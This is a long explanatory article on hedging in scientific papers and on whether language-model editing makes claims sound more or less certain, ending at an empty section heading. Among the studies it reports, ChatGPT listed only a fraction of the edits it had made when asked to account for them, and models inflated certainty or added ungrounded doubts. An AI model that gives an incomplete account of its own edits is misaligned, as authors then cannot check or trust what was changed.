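# AI-assisted writing, hedging in scientific claims, and readers' trust

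## How research papers express uncertainty, and what it means to trust them correctly

Scientists usually qualify their findings with words that show how sure they are, such as "may" or "suggests", and phrases that limit where the finding holds, such as "in this sample of mice". Linguists have studied these qualifiers since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have begun to write with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that rewords a paragraph can also change how certain it sounds, and someone who reads only the published version cannot tell. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, whether it makes claims sound more or less certain, and how much it matters to readers.

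Take an invented trial. For three years, 900 people over 65 with diabetes took either a statin (a common cholesterol-lowering drug) or a placebo, and the statin group had somewhat fewer heart attacks and strokes. The authors could write any of these sentences:

1. Statin treatment may have reduced cardiovascular events in older adults with diabetes.
2. Our results clearly demonstrate that statin treatment reduced cardiovascular events in older adults with diabetes.
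3. Statin treatment may have reduced cardiovascular events.
4. Statins reduce cardiovascular events.

In the first sentence, the authors claim only that the drug is a plausible reason for the difference in patients like these, so they would not be wrong if a larger trial found no effect. With "clearly demonstrate", they stake their credibility on the effect, though still only for older people with diabetes. If they don't mention the patients, the claim is still tentative, but a healthy forty-year-old could think it applies to them. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" leaves out the doubt, the patients and the past tense. It commits the authors to a claim about statins in general, without indicating how many people benefit.

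A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may", that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim. Boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrate", raise it. A caveat, such as "in older adults with diabetes", is a statement that limits where or how far a claim holds. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) defines generics as present-tense generalisations without a quantifier such as "some" or "many", and gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Generics are vague about how widely they apply. For example, "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" can mean some people, many people or everyone.

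### What hedges are for

Much later work on hedging builds on that of the linguist Ken Hyland. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, Hyland (2005) drew on interviews with academics and several collections of journal articles to explain why scientists hedge. One reason is precision. A biologist writes "X may cause Y" because that reflects the state of knowledge, and "X causes Y" would be bolder and less accurate. Hedges also protect the writer, since a claim that later collapses does its author less harm if they never fully committed to it. Finally, hedges are a courtesy to colleagues, because "we suggest" presents a claim as provisional until readers have weighed it, whereas a flat assertion gives them no part in deciding whether to accept it. Hyland adds that these motives usually overlap and that it is often impossible to tell which lies behind a particular hedge.

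A missing hedge is hard to interpret because a word like "may" can be there for precision or only for politeness. Readers lose information about the evidence when a rewrite deletes the first kind, but very little when it deletes the second. Counting deleted hedges doesn't show which kind was lost.

Medicine has a scheme for matching the wording of a claim to the strength of its evidence. GRADE, a system for rating how reliable a body of medical evidence is, has four levels of certainty, and *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) gives each level its own wording. High-certainty evidence gets "X reduces the outcome", moderate gets "X probably reduces", and low gets "X may reduce". At the lowest level, authors write that the evidence is very uncertain. The paper gives the example of a review of cataract surgery, in which waiving the fees nearly doubled uptake (a risk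 ratio of 1.94) but the evidence was of low certainty. Reporting the increase without the low certainty leads readers to think that free surgery does raise uptake, when nobody knows for sure. Some of the people surveyed for the paper still objected that "may" could equally be read as "may not". Ordinary research papers follow no such code, so their readers have to guess how much doubt "may" expresses.

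### Stronger claims with every hedge in place

Changing "statin use may be associated with fewer heart attacks" to "statin use may prevent heart attacks" keeps the "may", but the verb "prevent" turns a claim about correlation into one about causation.

Researchers disagree about how much causation a verb implies. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022) examined 1,170 articles from leading health journals, none of them randomised trials, and identified the words linking an exposure to an outcome. "Associate" was the main linking word in 45.7% of abstracts, and "cause" in only nine abstracts. The study also had 47 reviewers, most of them trained in epidemiology or a related field, rate how causal each word sounds. They rated "correlate" and "associate" near the bottom and "affect" and "prevent" much higher, but came close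 to consensus only on "cause". More than half (26 of 47) thought "associate" implied at least some causation. Choosing "associate" is therefore less effective at preventing a causal reading than authors tend to assume, although it still implies less causation than "prevent".

Scope can change just as quietly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, describe three ways in which a summary broadens a finding:

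- A statement about a counted group becomes a generic, so that "75% of the patients improved" turns into "patients improve".
- The past tense becomes the present, and a report on one sample now sounds like a standing fact.
- A description becomes advice. "Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from this therapy" turns into "doctors should recommend this therapy".

Each of these changes can be made without altering a hedge word. Peters and Chin-Yee stress that not every generic is a mistake, because good evidence sometimes warrants a general statement. Overgeneralisation means stating a finding more broadly than the study supports, but Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether a summary is broader than the text it summarises. They did not check whether the original text already overgeneralised, so a summary can pass their test and still claim too much.

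### Truth, expressed certainty and trust

How sure a text sounds about a claim (its expressed certainty) is separate from whether the claim is true, since writers can hedge true claims and state false ones without hedging. Expressed certainty is also not a dependable guide to how sure the author is. A sociologist who wanted to sound strong and committed in print told Hyland, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say."

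Readers' trust is a separate matter, and it should be judged by its calibration, meaning how closely their trust in claims matches how often such claims hold up. Readers who feel about 70% sure of a batch of findings are well calibrated if roughly seven in ten of those findings survive further testing. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models reword scientific and medical text, also distinguishes expressed certainty from truth and from calibration, though it refers to the calibration of a model's own confidence.

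Readers need resolution as well as calibration to trust papers correctly. Resolution is how well they can tell stronger claims from weaker ones. Suppose half the findings in a field hold up, and a reader gives each one a 50% chance of being right. That reader is perfectly calibrated, but their estimates don't help anyone choose which findings to build on.

How much harm a change in wording could do depends on whether readers can still tell weak claims from strong ones. If every paper in a field began to sound somewhat more confident by the same amount, experienced readers could learn to adjust for it, and their calibration would recover. But if weak claims came to sound like strong ones, no uniform adjustment would help. Readers would have to judge the strength of each claim from the methods and data, which they might not check.

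### How researchers measure hedging

The oldest way to measure hedging is to search a body of papers for listed words that weaken a claim (hedges) or strengthen it (boosters), then report a rate per thousand words. This takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it also counts those words when they are used in other senses. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, searched 240 articles for over 200 items and then read every hit. "Show" is a booster in "the results show", but not when a teacher asks pupils to show their work. "Could" sometimes describes only ability, as when a piece of software could not do something. *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles* distinguishes two uses of "indicate". The word states a plain fact when an empty table cell indicates that nobody ran a query, but an inference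 when a missing protein indicates that a gene is required.

Lists also combine different kinds of vagueness. *Intuition-Talk*, a paper on the language of philosophers, separates shields such as "it seems that", which concern how well supported a claim is, from approximators such as "sort of", which make its content less precise. Yang and Guo's list includes "about" and "approximately", so "about 900 patients" counts as a hedge even if the author has no doubts about the finding.

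Reading every match is impossible at scale, so Puy, Bacon and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*, applied a list of 372 terms to about 755,000 abstracts. They asked ChatGPT for a first draft of the list and extended it from earlier studies. Five team members then sorted the terms independently, with about 95% agreement. This shows that people agree on what the words usually do, but it doesn't show what the words do in a particular sentence.

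Word lists also miss doubt expressed without any of the listed words. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, had trained annotators rate how certain scientific findings sounded on a six-point scale. The number of hedges in a sentence correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.55). One sentence in their data, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", plainly expresses doubt but contains no hedge from their list. Even the 0.55 correlation may overstate how well counting hedges works. Pei and Jurgens deliberately picked many of the findings so that half contained a hedge, and when they gave a simple statistical model only hedge-word frequencies, its predictions on the test data had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.02).

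Their alternative was a trained classifier, a program that learns from human ratings to score new sentences. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.63 on the full test set and at 0.57 on findings drawn at random. This is better than counting words but still imprecise for single sentences. Belem and colleagues tested classifiers of this type on texts whose certainty they had deliberately raised or lowered. The scores bunched near the top of the scale, making it hard to tell a moderately certain text from a very certain one. A classifier can therefore compare large collections of papers and still miss the small changes in certainty that a light edit produces.

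For that reason Belem and colleagues compare texts in pairs. A judge sees two versions of the same finding, without knowing which is the original, and decides which sounds more certain, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". If *c* stands for how certain a text sounds, the quantity of interest is the difference

*c*(rewrite) − *c*(source).

A positive difference, where the rewrite sounds more certain than its source about the same claim, is called certainty inflation. If the rewrite was meant to keep the meaning, a difference in either direction is called certainty distortion.

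People are inconsistent judges. When 129 of them rated 240 pairs, their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Belem and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, for most of the judging. It judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and they counted contradictory verdicts as ties. The model's judgements correlated with the average human view at 0.47, against 0.34 for a typical individual. So it is at least as good as one more person on the panel, though that is a low bar when people agree this little. A model that judges other models' prose might also miss the same problems they do. And pairwise judgement needs a source text for comparison, so it cannot show whether a published paper on its own is too confident.

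### Differences between fields and sections

Hyland counted hedges in 56 articles from eight disciplines and found an average of 14.6 per thousand words, or about 85 per paper. Hedges were about twice as common in marketing (20.0), philosophy (18.5) and applied linguistics (18.0) as in physics (9.6) and electrical engineering (8.2), with biology in between at 13.6. According to Hyland, this is because physicists and engineers write for readers who share their background and methods, while authors in the humanities and social sciences can take less for granted and so have to argue for more.

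In the 2020 articles that Yang and Guo examined, hedges were only slightly more common in education (8.8 per thousand words) than in physics (7.1). Boosters varied far more. Mechanical engineers used 9.3 per thousand words, more than their number of hedges, while education researchers used only 4.4. Puy and colleagues found much the same pattern in abstracts, with philosophy, classics and history leaning towards hedges and every physical science they sampled leaning towards boosters.

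Some of that confidence may come from the word lists used to measure it. Among the terms that Puy and colleagues count as boosters, the ones typical of the physical sciences include "solution", "predict" and "efficiency", which physicists and engineers need for ordinary technical description. *A discourse analysis of the macro-structure, metadiscoursal and microdiscoursal features*, however, used a different list on 500 abstracts and found the fewest boosters in the physical sciences and the most in the life sciences. Of the 40 uses of "prove" in those abstracts, 33 came from the formal sciences, where the word can refer to an actual proof and need not add emphasis. The broad contrast in hedging between the humanities and physics looks solid, but rankings by boosters depend heavily on which words are counted.

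Hedging also varies between sections of a paper. Yang and Guo, reviewing earlier studies, note that writers tend to use boosters in abstracts, where they promote the article, and to express doubt in discussions, where they interpret results. Causal wording seems to follow a different pattern, since Haber and colleagues found it about equally strong in both sections. Researchers who compare hedging across years or between authors therefore have to hold field and section fixed, or they may mistake a change in the mix of papers for a change in caution.

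### What researchers ask language models to do

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to occur in which contexts, and it writes by producing likely continuations. Further training adjusts its style. As Peters and colleagues point out, such models arguably have no beliefs. A "may" in a model's output appears because the preceding text and the training made it likely, and it need not reflect anyone's doubt.

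Researchers use AI models to polish manuscripts, which means asking a model to improve the language of a text without asking it to check the claims. They also use models to revise passages in response to reviewers' comments, draft new sections from notes or results, and summarise their own or other people's finished papers. An editor or reviewer may use a model as an AI reviewer, which reads a paper and scores it.

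Checking whether a model has expressed the right level of certainty requires different tests for these tasks. Polishing should not change how certain a claim sounds, so comparing the polished text with the source will reveal any distortion. A similar comparison works for the claims a summary keeps. In a revision after peer review, the author may want the certainty to change because a reviewer asked for softer claims. When a model drafts from a table of results, there is no earlier sentence to compare, so the draft can only be checked against the evidence itself. The model can err by claiming too much or by adding an ungrounded qualification, which is a doubt or limit that nothing in the material supports.

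## Three views of what language models do to scientific caution

Suppose the scientists who ran the statin trial write that the drug "may have reduced cardiovascular events in older adults with diabetes", ask a model to polish the paragraph, and get back "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Some researchers think models typically make this kind of change, and that readers will believe more than the evidence supports. Others think the same model could just as easily have added a doubt, depending on the prompt. A third view is that the change matters little, because careful readers never learned much from "may".

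### Models strip caution and mislead readers

Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, found fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They wrote that the change is consistent with AI-assisted writing "stripping epistemic caution", meaning caution about what the authors know. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats a paper as a series of commitments about knowledge, and warns that an AI system must not turn uncertainty into certainty, or association into causation, "merely to produce smoother prose". *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper about an algorithm for training neural networks, warns of "closure failure", a term from Beneventano and colleagues for when a manuscript's wording settles a question before anyone has adequately checked the claim. The warning is relevant to the paper itself, because AI wrote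 all of it except the section containing the warning.

These are worries about the text. Getting from there to misled readers takes a longer argument, and different people defend different parts of it. In full, it has five premises:

1. Hedges and caveats carry information about how strong the evidence is.
2. Models remove more of them than they add.
3. Authors let these edits stand.
4. Readers do not adjust for the missing hedges.
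5. Peer review and citation do not restore the lost information.

The conclusion is that published papers lose warnings about weak evidence, and that readers trust weak findings too much as a result.

GRADE offers the clearest support for the idea that hedges carry information, because it ties "may" to low-certainty evidence. Qualifiers can convey information in ordinary papers too. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) argues that words such as "may", "suggests" and "is associated with" can be "claim-defining rather than ornamental", so an editor who changes them may change the finding.

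Belem and colleagues found that most of the models they tested raised the certainty of a text more often than they lowered it. One explanation they suggest but did not test is that training may favour answers that sound fluent and decisive.

Authors could restore the hedges, but they may not notice that any are missing, because they asked for better English and the new sentence is shorter and grammatical. They also can't rely on the model's own account of its changes. In *Will ChatGPT’s Free Language Editing Service Level the Playing Field*, Lingard, Chandritilake and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to list and explain its edits. It repeatedly listed only a fraction of them, such as two of the ten changes it made to one sentence.

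Readers are in a worse position than authors because they have no earlier draft for comparison. Peters and colleagues warn that generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" can prompt overgeneralisation, especially when audiences interpret them differently. In the study behind *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants who learned that an abstract involved AI assistance expressed more trust in it, although this knowledge might be expected to make people more sceptical.

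Reviewers and later authors may not restore a caveat that a paper has lost. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, warns that as papers become easier to produce, checking them may take more time than reviewers have. Reviewers may also be losing a useful clue. Mathijs De Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley, explains in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that poor writing used to go with poorer research. In papers written with models, polished and complex prose now often accompanies work that is not good enough for publication. AI reviewers may make things worse, since *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that they scored human-written papers higher after a model had polished them, and scored papers about the limitations of AI models lower than comparable papers on other topics. A later author who relies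 on the wording of the statin paper cannot pass on a caveat that it no longer contains.

### Why the conclusion needs all five premises

If authors write "may" out of habit, regardless of their evidence, a model that deletes it doesn't deprive readers of a warning. Readers might trust the statin finding more, but they would also trust well-supported findings more, by about the same amount.

If models add as many hedges as they remove, readers will trust some claims too much and others too little. That is still a problem, but not a general drift towards overconfidence.

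The remaining premises concern people who could undo the damage. An author who compares the two versions can put "may" back before anyone else sees the paper. The Muon paper went through a similar check. Its authors inspected the theorem statements and experimental logs themselves, and told the AI system to weaken or remove claims with incomplete support. A reviewer can ask the author to restore the missing reference to the patients. Readers can protect themselves by discounting confident prose or looking at the trial's results. Later citations can do less, because a review article that describes the trial cautiously helps its own readers but not those who saw only the original.

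Each premise can also be partly true, in which case the harm shrinks at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 hedges reflect weak evidence and models remove a net 20% of those, or 120. Authors restore a third, which leaves 80, and reviewers restore a quarter of the rest, which leaves 60. If readers adjust for half of these, they take 30 weak claims at face value. If authors restored nine in ten instead of a third, readers would take only four or five at face value. A study of how many hedges models delete therefore measures only one of the factors that determine the harm. The steps may also depend on each other, since authors who accept every edit may also be the ones who were careless with their evidence.

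### Models have no fixed direction

The main objection to this argument is that it generalizes too broadly about models. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT versions added many ungrounded qualifications when the request mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns, while older versions added far fewer. When asked only to polish the text, the recent versions produced no more of these qualifications than the originals contained. If the statin researchers had asked a recent version to prepare their paragraph for critical reviewers, the result might have expressed more doubt than their draft.

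In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a response to Peters and Chin-Yee's study of summaries, Grawitch points out that what counts as a mistake depends on what you think summaries are for. A patient who wants to know what a drug does needs a different amount of detail from a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it. But a summary that presents a doubtful effect as definite serves neither of them well.

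Academic fields also differ in how much they hedge. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate the claims in articles from a range of journals. Claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. Hedges appeared in nearly all articles in most fields, but were less universal in *Fractal and Fractional* and *Electronics*, perhaps because mathematical results often don't need them. Hyland's counts showed a similar contrast, with more hedging in philosophy than in engineering. If a model hedged at the same middling rate in every field, it would add hedges to engineering papers and remove them from philosophy papers. Whether or not models work this way, researchers who study a single field could find either effect and mistake it for a general rule.

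Finally, hedging was already changing before ChatGPT. OncoDaily's *Bold Claims and Lost Nuances* (2023) describes a study that found words such as "might" and "probably" became much rarer in one leading journal over two decades, nearly all of them before ChatGPT's release. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a paper on detecting exaggerated claims, cites earlier research reporting a similar decline in academic writing. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) found that after 2022 the trend in hedging shifted downwards in preprints on AI, statistics and quantitative biology, but upwards in medical preprints. They do not attribute these changes to language models.

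This is a good case against a universal tendency to remove hedges, but models could still make hedging misleading. Suppose one statin trial is weak and another is strong. The weak trial's researchers ask for a punchier abstract, and the model drops their "may". The strong trial's researchers ask for a version that will satisfy a hostile reviewer, and the model adds doubts that their data do not justify. The total number of hedges stays the same, but a reader who relies on the wording would now rank the two trials in the wrong order. In the terms used earlier, resolution has got worse although average certainty has not changed.

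Those who worry about lost caution also reply that how much the variety of possible requests weakens their argument depends on which requests researchers actually make. If most only ask for polishing, what models do in response matters far more than what they do when asked to anticipate criticism.

### Hedges are a poor guide to evidence

Long before chatbots, *Users' guide to detecting misleading claims in clinical research reports* (Montori, Jaeschke and colleagues, 2004) advised clinicians to read only a paper's methods and results and to skip the discussion, where authors interpret their findings. Its example is a pair of systematic reviews of albumin, a protein given in intravenous fluids. Both reviews covered a similar set of small, methodologically weak trials, and both produced estimates suggesting that albumin may increase deaths, with confidence intervals (the range of effects compatible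 with the data) that included a considerable increase. Yet one group of authors took a strong position that albumin is dangerous, and the other took a strong position that it is not. Each position matched the interests of the review's funder.

The numbers in the two reviews were similar, but a reader who trusted the wording could have reached either conclusion. On this view, a model that changes the tone of a discussion section is tampering with something careful readers should not have relied on anyway.

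Montori and colleagues were writing about biased interpretation in general, but an objector could go further and say that most hedges are empty. The objection has some merit. Hyland found that writers also hedge out of politeness or self-protection, and readers disagree about how much causation even "associate" implies. And if nearly every article contains hedges, a reader learns very little about an article by finding one in it.

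But even if most individual hedges are uninformative, removing them can still do harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a field produces 50 strong findings and 50 weak ones, and authors hedge 40 of the strong ones and 45 of the weak ones. Of the 85 hedged findings, 45 are weak, or about 53%, so readers learn almost nothing from seeing a hedge. Of the 15 unhedged findings, 10 are strong, or about 67%, so readers learn more when a hedge is absent. If a model deletes every hedge, readers can no longer distinguish those 15 findings from the other 85.

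*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* suggests a more useful distinction, between limits that come from the evidence and conventions that belong to a field's style. An editor can adapt the conventions but has to preserve the limits. In the statin paper, an editor could cut "we would cautiously suggest that" without much loss, but would have to keep "in older adults with diabetes." The word "may" could belong to either group, and a single paragraph often doesn't give a model enough information to determine which.

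The advice to read the methods and results also works only if people follow it. In *A sparkling, glittery threat to evidence based practice*, O'Connell describes asking students on a master's module in evidence-based practice which parts of a paper they routinely read. Almost all admitted to reading the abstract, some only its conclusion, and almost none claimed with any conviction to read the methods or results in detail. This is an anecdote from one lecturer's classes, but the students were there to learn how to use evidence. Montori and colleagues suggest that busy clinicians instead read the abstracts in evidence-based secondary publications, but this helps only when someone else has already read the paper carefully.

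### The case for AI editing in a second language

Hedges are an even less reliable guide when authors are writing in a second language. Belem and colleagues note that hedging conventions vary considerably between languages. Writers who carry over habits from their first language may sound too sure in English, or too timid, without meaning to. An edit that changes how certain a claim sounds can therefore be a correction. If a researcher writes "this proves" without knowing how strong it sounds, a model that changes it to "this suggests" brings the text closer to what they meant.

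The wider case for AI editing is about fairness. Lingard and colleagues point out that every stage of writing takes longer in a second language, and authors may also have to pay for translation or professional editing. Lingard and colleagues quote several researchers who hoped ChatGPT would help, including van Dis, Bollen and colleagues, who expected it to "level the playing field" by removing language barriers. In Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’*, Chengzhi Zhang, a researcher in Nanjing, says he believes that using language models for academic writing brings more benefits than drawbacks because it helps scholars express their ideas concisely and clearly, although his own study found that abstracts had become harder to read.

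Two small studies from late 2023 show how this works in practice. In the first, Lingard, a writing scholar, and six health researchers who were not native English speakers gave ChatGPT 17 paragraphs to edit. Some edits were clear improvements, such as splitting a long sentence in two, but many only swapped one synonym for another, and some made the wording more elaborate or assertive, such as changing "growing" to "increasingly prevalent". One researcher would have accepted only two of nine changes. All six agreed that they had to check the edits critically, but found it hard to judge whether the edits were good. Lingard and colleagues call this a catch-22, since the people most likely to need the editing may lack the knowledge and confidence to assess it.

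The second study is more encouraging. Gravel, Dion and colleagues (2024), in *Will ChatGPT-4 improve the quality of medical abstracts?*, asked 24 researchers for abstracts that they planned to submit to a paediatrics conference. ChatGPT rewrote each one for clarity, and the researchers then produced a final version, using as much of the rewrite as they wanted. They rated their originals 82 out of 100 on average, ChatGPT's versions 65 and their final versions 90. Three of the study's investigators, who didn't know which version they were reading, also preferred the final abstracts, but by only about one point. Eighteen of the 24 researchers were uncomfortable with submitting ChatGPT's version unedited, mostly because it left out important information. In many abstracts it had dropped the confidence intervals, which Montori and colleagues would want readers to look at.

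So these authors did not simply accept the edits. But they had been asked to look for errors as part of a study, and probably read the rewrites more closely than someone facing a deadline would. The average gain was 11 points for researchers who were moderately comfortable in English, 8 for those who were quite comfortable and 5 for those who were very comfortable, a pattern that could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.062). If it is real, the writers who gain most from AI editing may also find it hardest to notice when an edit has changed their claim. Both studies used models that are now old. Newer models may edit better, but a writer who can't tell the difference between "suggests" and "shows" will still have trouble checking the edits.

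### Which premises each view denies

Anyone who thinks that models strip caution and mislead readers has to accept all five premises. The other two groups reject the argument at different points:

| Premise | Those who think models have no fixed direction | Those who think hedges are a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges carry information about the evidence | Can accept it, if comparisons stay within a field | Deny it for many hedges |
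| Models remove more hedges than they add | Deny it as a general rule | Can accept it |
| Authors let the edits stand | Can accept it | Can accept it |
| Readers do not adjust | Can accept it | Deny it for readers who go to the methods and results |
| Review and citation do not restore the lost information | Can accept it | Can accept it, but think little was lost |

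## Has hedging declined in published papers, and are language models the cause?

In some fields, hedges have become rarer in papers since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, as they would if authors were letting language models delete them. But hedging was already declining in parts of science long before then, and in medical preprints it has recently been more common than expected from the earlier trend.

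### Machine-learning papers before and after ChatGPT

Jang and colleagues collected 44,946 papers from four leading machine-learning conferences from 2020 to 2025 and split them into papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. They counted ten hedges: "may", "might", "could", "possibly", "potentially", "suggest", "indicate", "appear", "seem" and "likely". The rate of hedges fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, a drop of 22.8%. The rate of seven assertive words, including "show", "demonstrate" and "outperform", barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

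These hedges fell by 22.8%, but they were already scarce. Jang and colleagues present the result as one about abstracts, which averaged 177 words in both periods. The average abstract therefore had 0.33 of these hedges before ChatGPT and 0.26 after, or about one fewer in every 13 abstracts. Roughly two-thirds or more of the older abstracts had none.

The fall is almost certainly not due to chance (*p* < 10⁻⁶³), but with this many papers even a tiny difference would pass a significance test. The reported effect size (*r* = −0.081) is more informative. It means that if you drew one abstract at random from each period, the older one would have the higher hedging rate about 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Readers wouldn't notice this from a few abstracts, but it could still matter if the missing hedges were mostly attached to weak findings.

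Some of the difference might come from which papers are in each group. About a third of the later papers are from two conferences, ICML and EMNLP, that have no papers in the earlier group. But hedging also fell at the two conferences that appear in both groups, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so the mix of conferences can't be the main explanation. The number of ICLR papers in the collection dropped from 3,783 in 2023 to 2,258 in 2024, while the numbers from NeurIPS and ICML rose. If, for example, the earlier ICLR years include rejected submissions and the later ones don't, selection could explain part of the fall in hedging there.

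Jang and colleagues take the flat rate of assertive words as evidence that language models caused the decline in hedging. They reason that if researchers' norms had simply become bolder, assertive words should have become more common as hedges became rarer. But hedging also declined without a rise in assertive words before scientists could write with AI. In the physics articles that Yang and Guo examined, hedges fell by 33.5% between 1960 and 1990, while boosters (assertive words) fell by only 8%. In mechanical engineering, hedges fell by 33.2% and boosters by 4%. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether language models or a change in fashion caused the recent decline.

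The total can also stay flat while the mix of listed words changes. If a model replaces "show" with "demonstrate", the sentence sounds a little more emphatic, but the count stays the same because both words are on the list.

### Four fields, month by month

Comparing two periods has a more basic weakness. Anything that was already declining before 2022 will be lower afterwards, whatever caused the decline. Hubarava and Ineichen dealt with this by estimating the earlier trend and asking whether it changed. They used 638,937 abstracts from the preprint servers arXiv and medRxiv, running to April 2026. The arXiv abstracts start in 2015 and the medical ones in June 2019. For each field they fitted this equation:

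*y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*I*ₜ + β₃*T*ₜ + εₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the average hedging rate in month *t*, and the other terms work as follows:

- β₀ is the level at the start, and β₁ is how much hedging rose or fell each month before ChatGPT.
- *I*ₜ is 0 until October 2022 and 1 from November 2022 on, so β₂ is the size of any sudden jump at that point.
- *T*ₜ counts the months since ChatGPT's release, so β₃ is the change in the monthly trend. The new trend is β₁ + β₃.
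- εₜ is the part of each month's average that the fitted lines miss.

The number that matters most is β₃, the slope change. To compare different features of the text, Hubarava and Ineichen converted it to a yearly figure and divided it by the standard deviation of the monthly averages before ChatGPT. They also extended the old trend through 2023 and 2024 and measured how far the real abstracts departed from it. All the changes in this table are in those standard deviations:

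| Field | Abstracts | Slope change in hedging, per year | Hedging in 2023–24, compared with the old trend | Certainty words in 2023–24, compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 403,247 | −1.31 | +0.09 | +3.43 |
| Statistics | 115,255 | −0.98 | −0.89 | +1.50 |
| Quantitative biology | 38,424 | −0.56 | −0.94 | +2.46 |
| Medicine | 82,011 | +0.81 | +0.91 | +1.98 |

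Hedging can become more common even when its slope change is negative. For example, hedges in some field might increase by 0.3 per thousand words each year until 2022 and by only 0.1 each year afterwards. Similarly, the positive figure for medicine could mean that hedging rose, or that it kept falling but more slowly. Hubarava and Ineichen write that hedging "declined" in the three arXiv fields and "increased" in medicine, but their tables give only slope changes and departures from the old trend, not the hedging rates themselves. The standard deviations also describe averages over hundreds or thousands of abstracts. These averages vary little from month to month, so a departure of one standard deviation may amount to very few words.

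The AI abstracts are the closest match to the papers that Jang and colleagues studied. If hedging had started to drop by 1.31 standard deviations a year in November 2022, the abstracts from 2023 and 2024 should have averaged about 1.5 standard deviations below the old trend. Instead, they stayed on it (+0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.46). Hedging must either have risen at first and then fallen, or have left the old trend mostly after 2024. Yet chatbots had already clearly changed vocabulary in those two years. "Delve", a word ChatGPT is known for overusing, was almost 13 standard deviations above its old trend in AI abstracts. If the models behind that surge were also deleting hedges on a large scale, hedging would probably have fallen below its trend in the same years. Newer models may treat hedges differently, which would fit a later fall.

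Jang and colleagues found that hedging in machine learning papers dropped by 22.8%, while Hubarava and Ineichen found that it stayed on trend. Hedging may already have been falling quickly before ChatGPT, in which case both results are right and most of the drop has an older cause. The drop may instead have come in 2025, but only 43% of Jang and colleagues' later papers are from that year, so hedging would have had to halve in that year alone. The different word lists may also explain the disagreement. Hubarava and Ineichen found certainty words well above trend in AI abstracts, whereas Jang and colleagues, using another list, found no change in assertive words. A year-by-year count of the conference papers would help to settle this, but Jang and colleagues report only the averages for the two periods.

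The rise in medicine also warrants caution. The earlier trend there is based on less than three and a half years of abstracts, most of them from the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical preprints covered an unusual mix of topics. Extending that trend may poorly predict what medical authors would have written in 2024 without AI.

Hubarava and Ineichen also tested their method by pretending that ChatGPT had come out in January of 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021. They often found changes in the same direction at these false dates, so some of the drift in scientific style began before ChatGPT's release. The change was largest at the true date in 19 of 20 comparisons, which covered features such as word length and em dashes but not hedging.

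### Engineering abstracts that look AI-edited

Neither study identifies which abstracts a model helped to write. Sanger and Maurer (2026) tried to do so in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* They searched 149,452 abstracts that the American Society of Civil Engineers published between 2000 and 2025 for style words that became far more common in 2024 and 2025 than earlier trends predicted. They found nine common words, including "enhance", "demonstrate" and "insight", and 69 rarer ones. They classed an abstract as probably AI-influenced if it contained at least two words from each group. By this test, 11.9% of abstracts in 2024 and 18.8% in 2025 were AI-influenced, compared with an average of under 1% before 2023.

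Hedging fell noticeably from about 2024, mostly in the AI-influenced abstracts. This is stronger evidence that language models are the cause than a fall across a whole field would be, because it links the decline in hedging to other signs of AI use. But Sanger and Maurer show the difference only in a graph, and describe it as statistically significant without stating its size.

Part of the gap may come from how Sanger and Maurer selected the abstracts. "Demonstrate" is one of the nine common words, and an author who writes "our results demonstrate" has usually chosen not to write "our results suggest". Selecting abstracts partly because they contain a booster therefore tends to favour those with fewer hedges, whoever wrote them. Almost 900 abstracts from before 2023, which a chatbot can't have written, meet the same test, but Sanger and Maurer left them out of their analysis of style. If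 these abstracts also contain fewer hedges than their neighbours, selecting by marker words explains some of the gap.

Counting hedges per sentence causes a smaller distortion. Sentences in the AI-influenced abstracts averaged about 24 words rather than 25, so the count would drop by about 4% even if authors hedged at the same rate per word. The mix of specialisms could matter more. In 2025, 34.6% of abstracts in construction journals looked AI-influenced, compared with 12.9% in geotechnical journals. If construction researchers have always hedged less, some of the difference in hedging between AI-influenced and other abstracts is due to specialism rather than AI.

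Hedging also declined slightly in the remaining abstracts. Sanger and Maurer suggest that some of these had AI help that their test missed, or that AI is influencing how people write unaided, but they say they can't rule out other factors.

### The decline before ChatGPT

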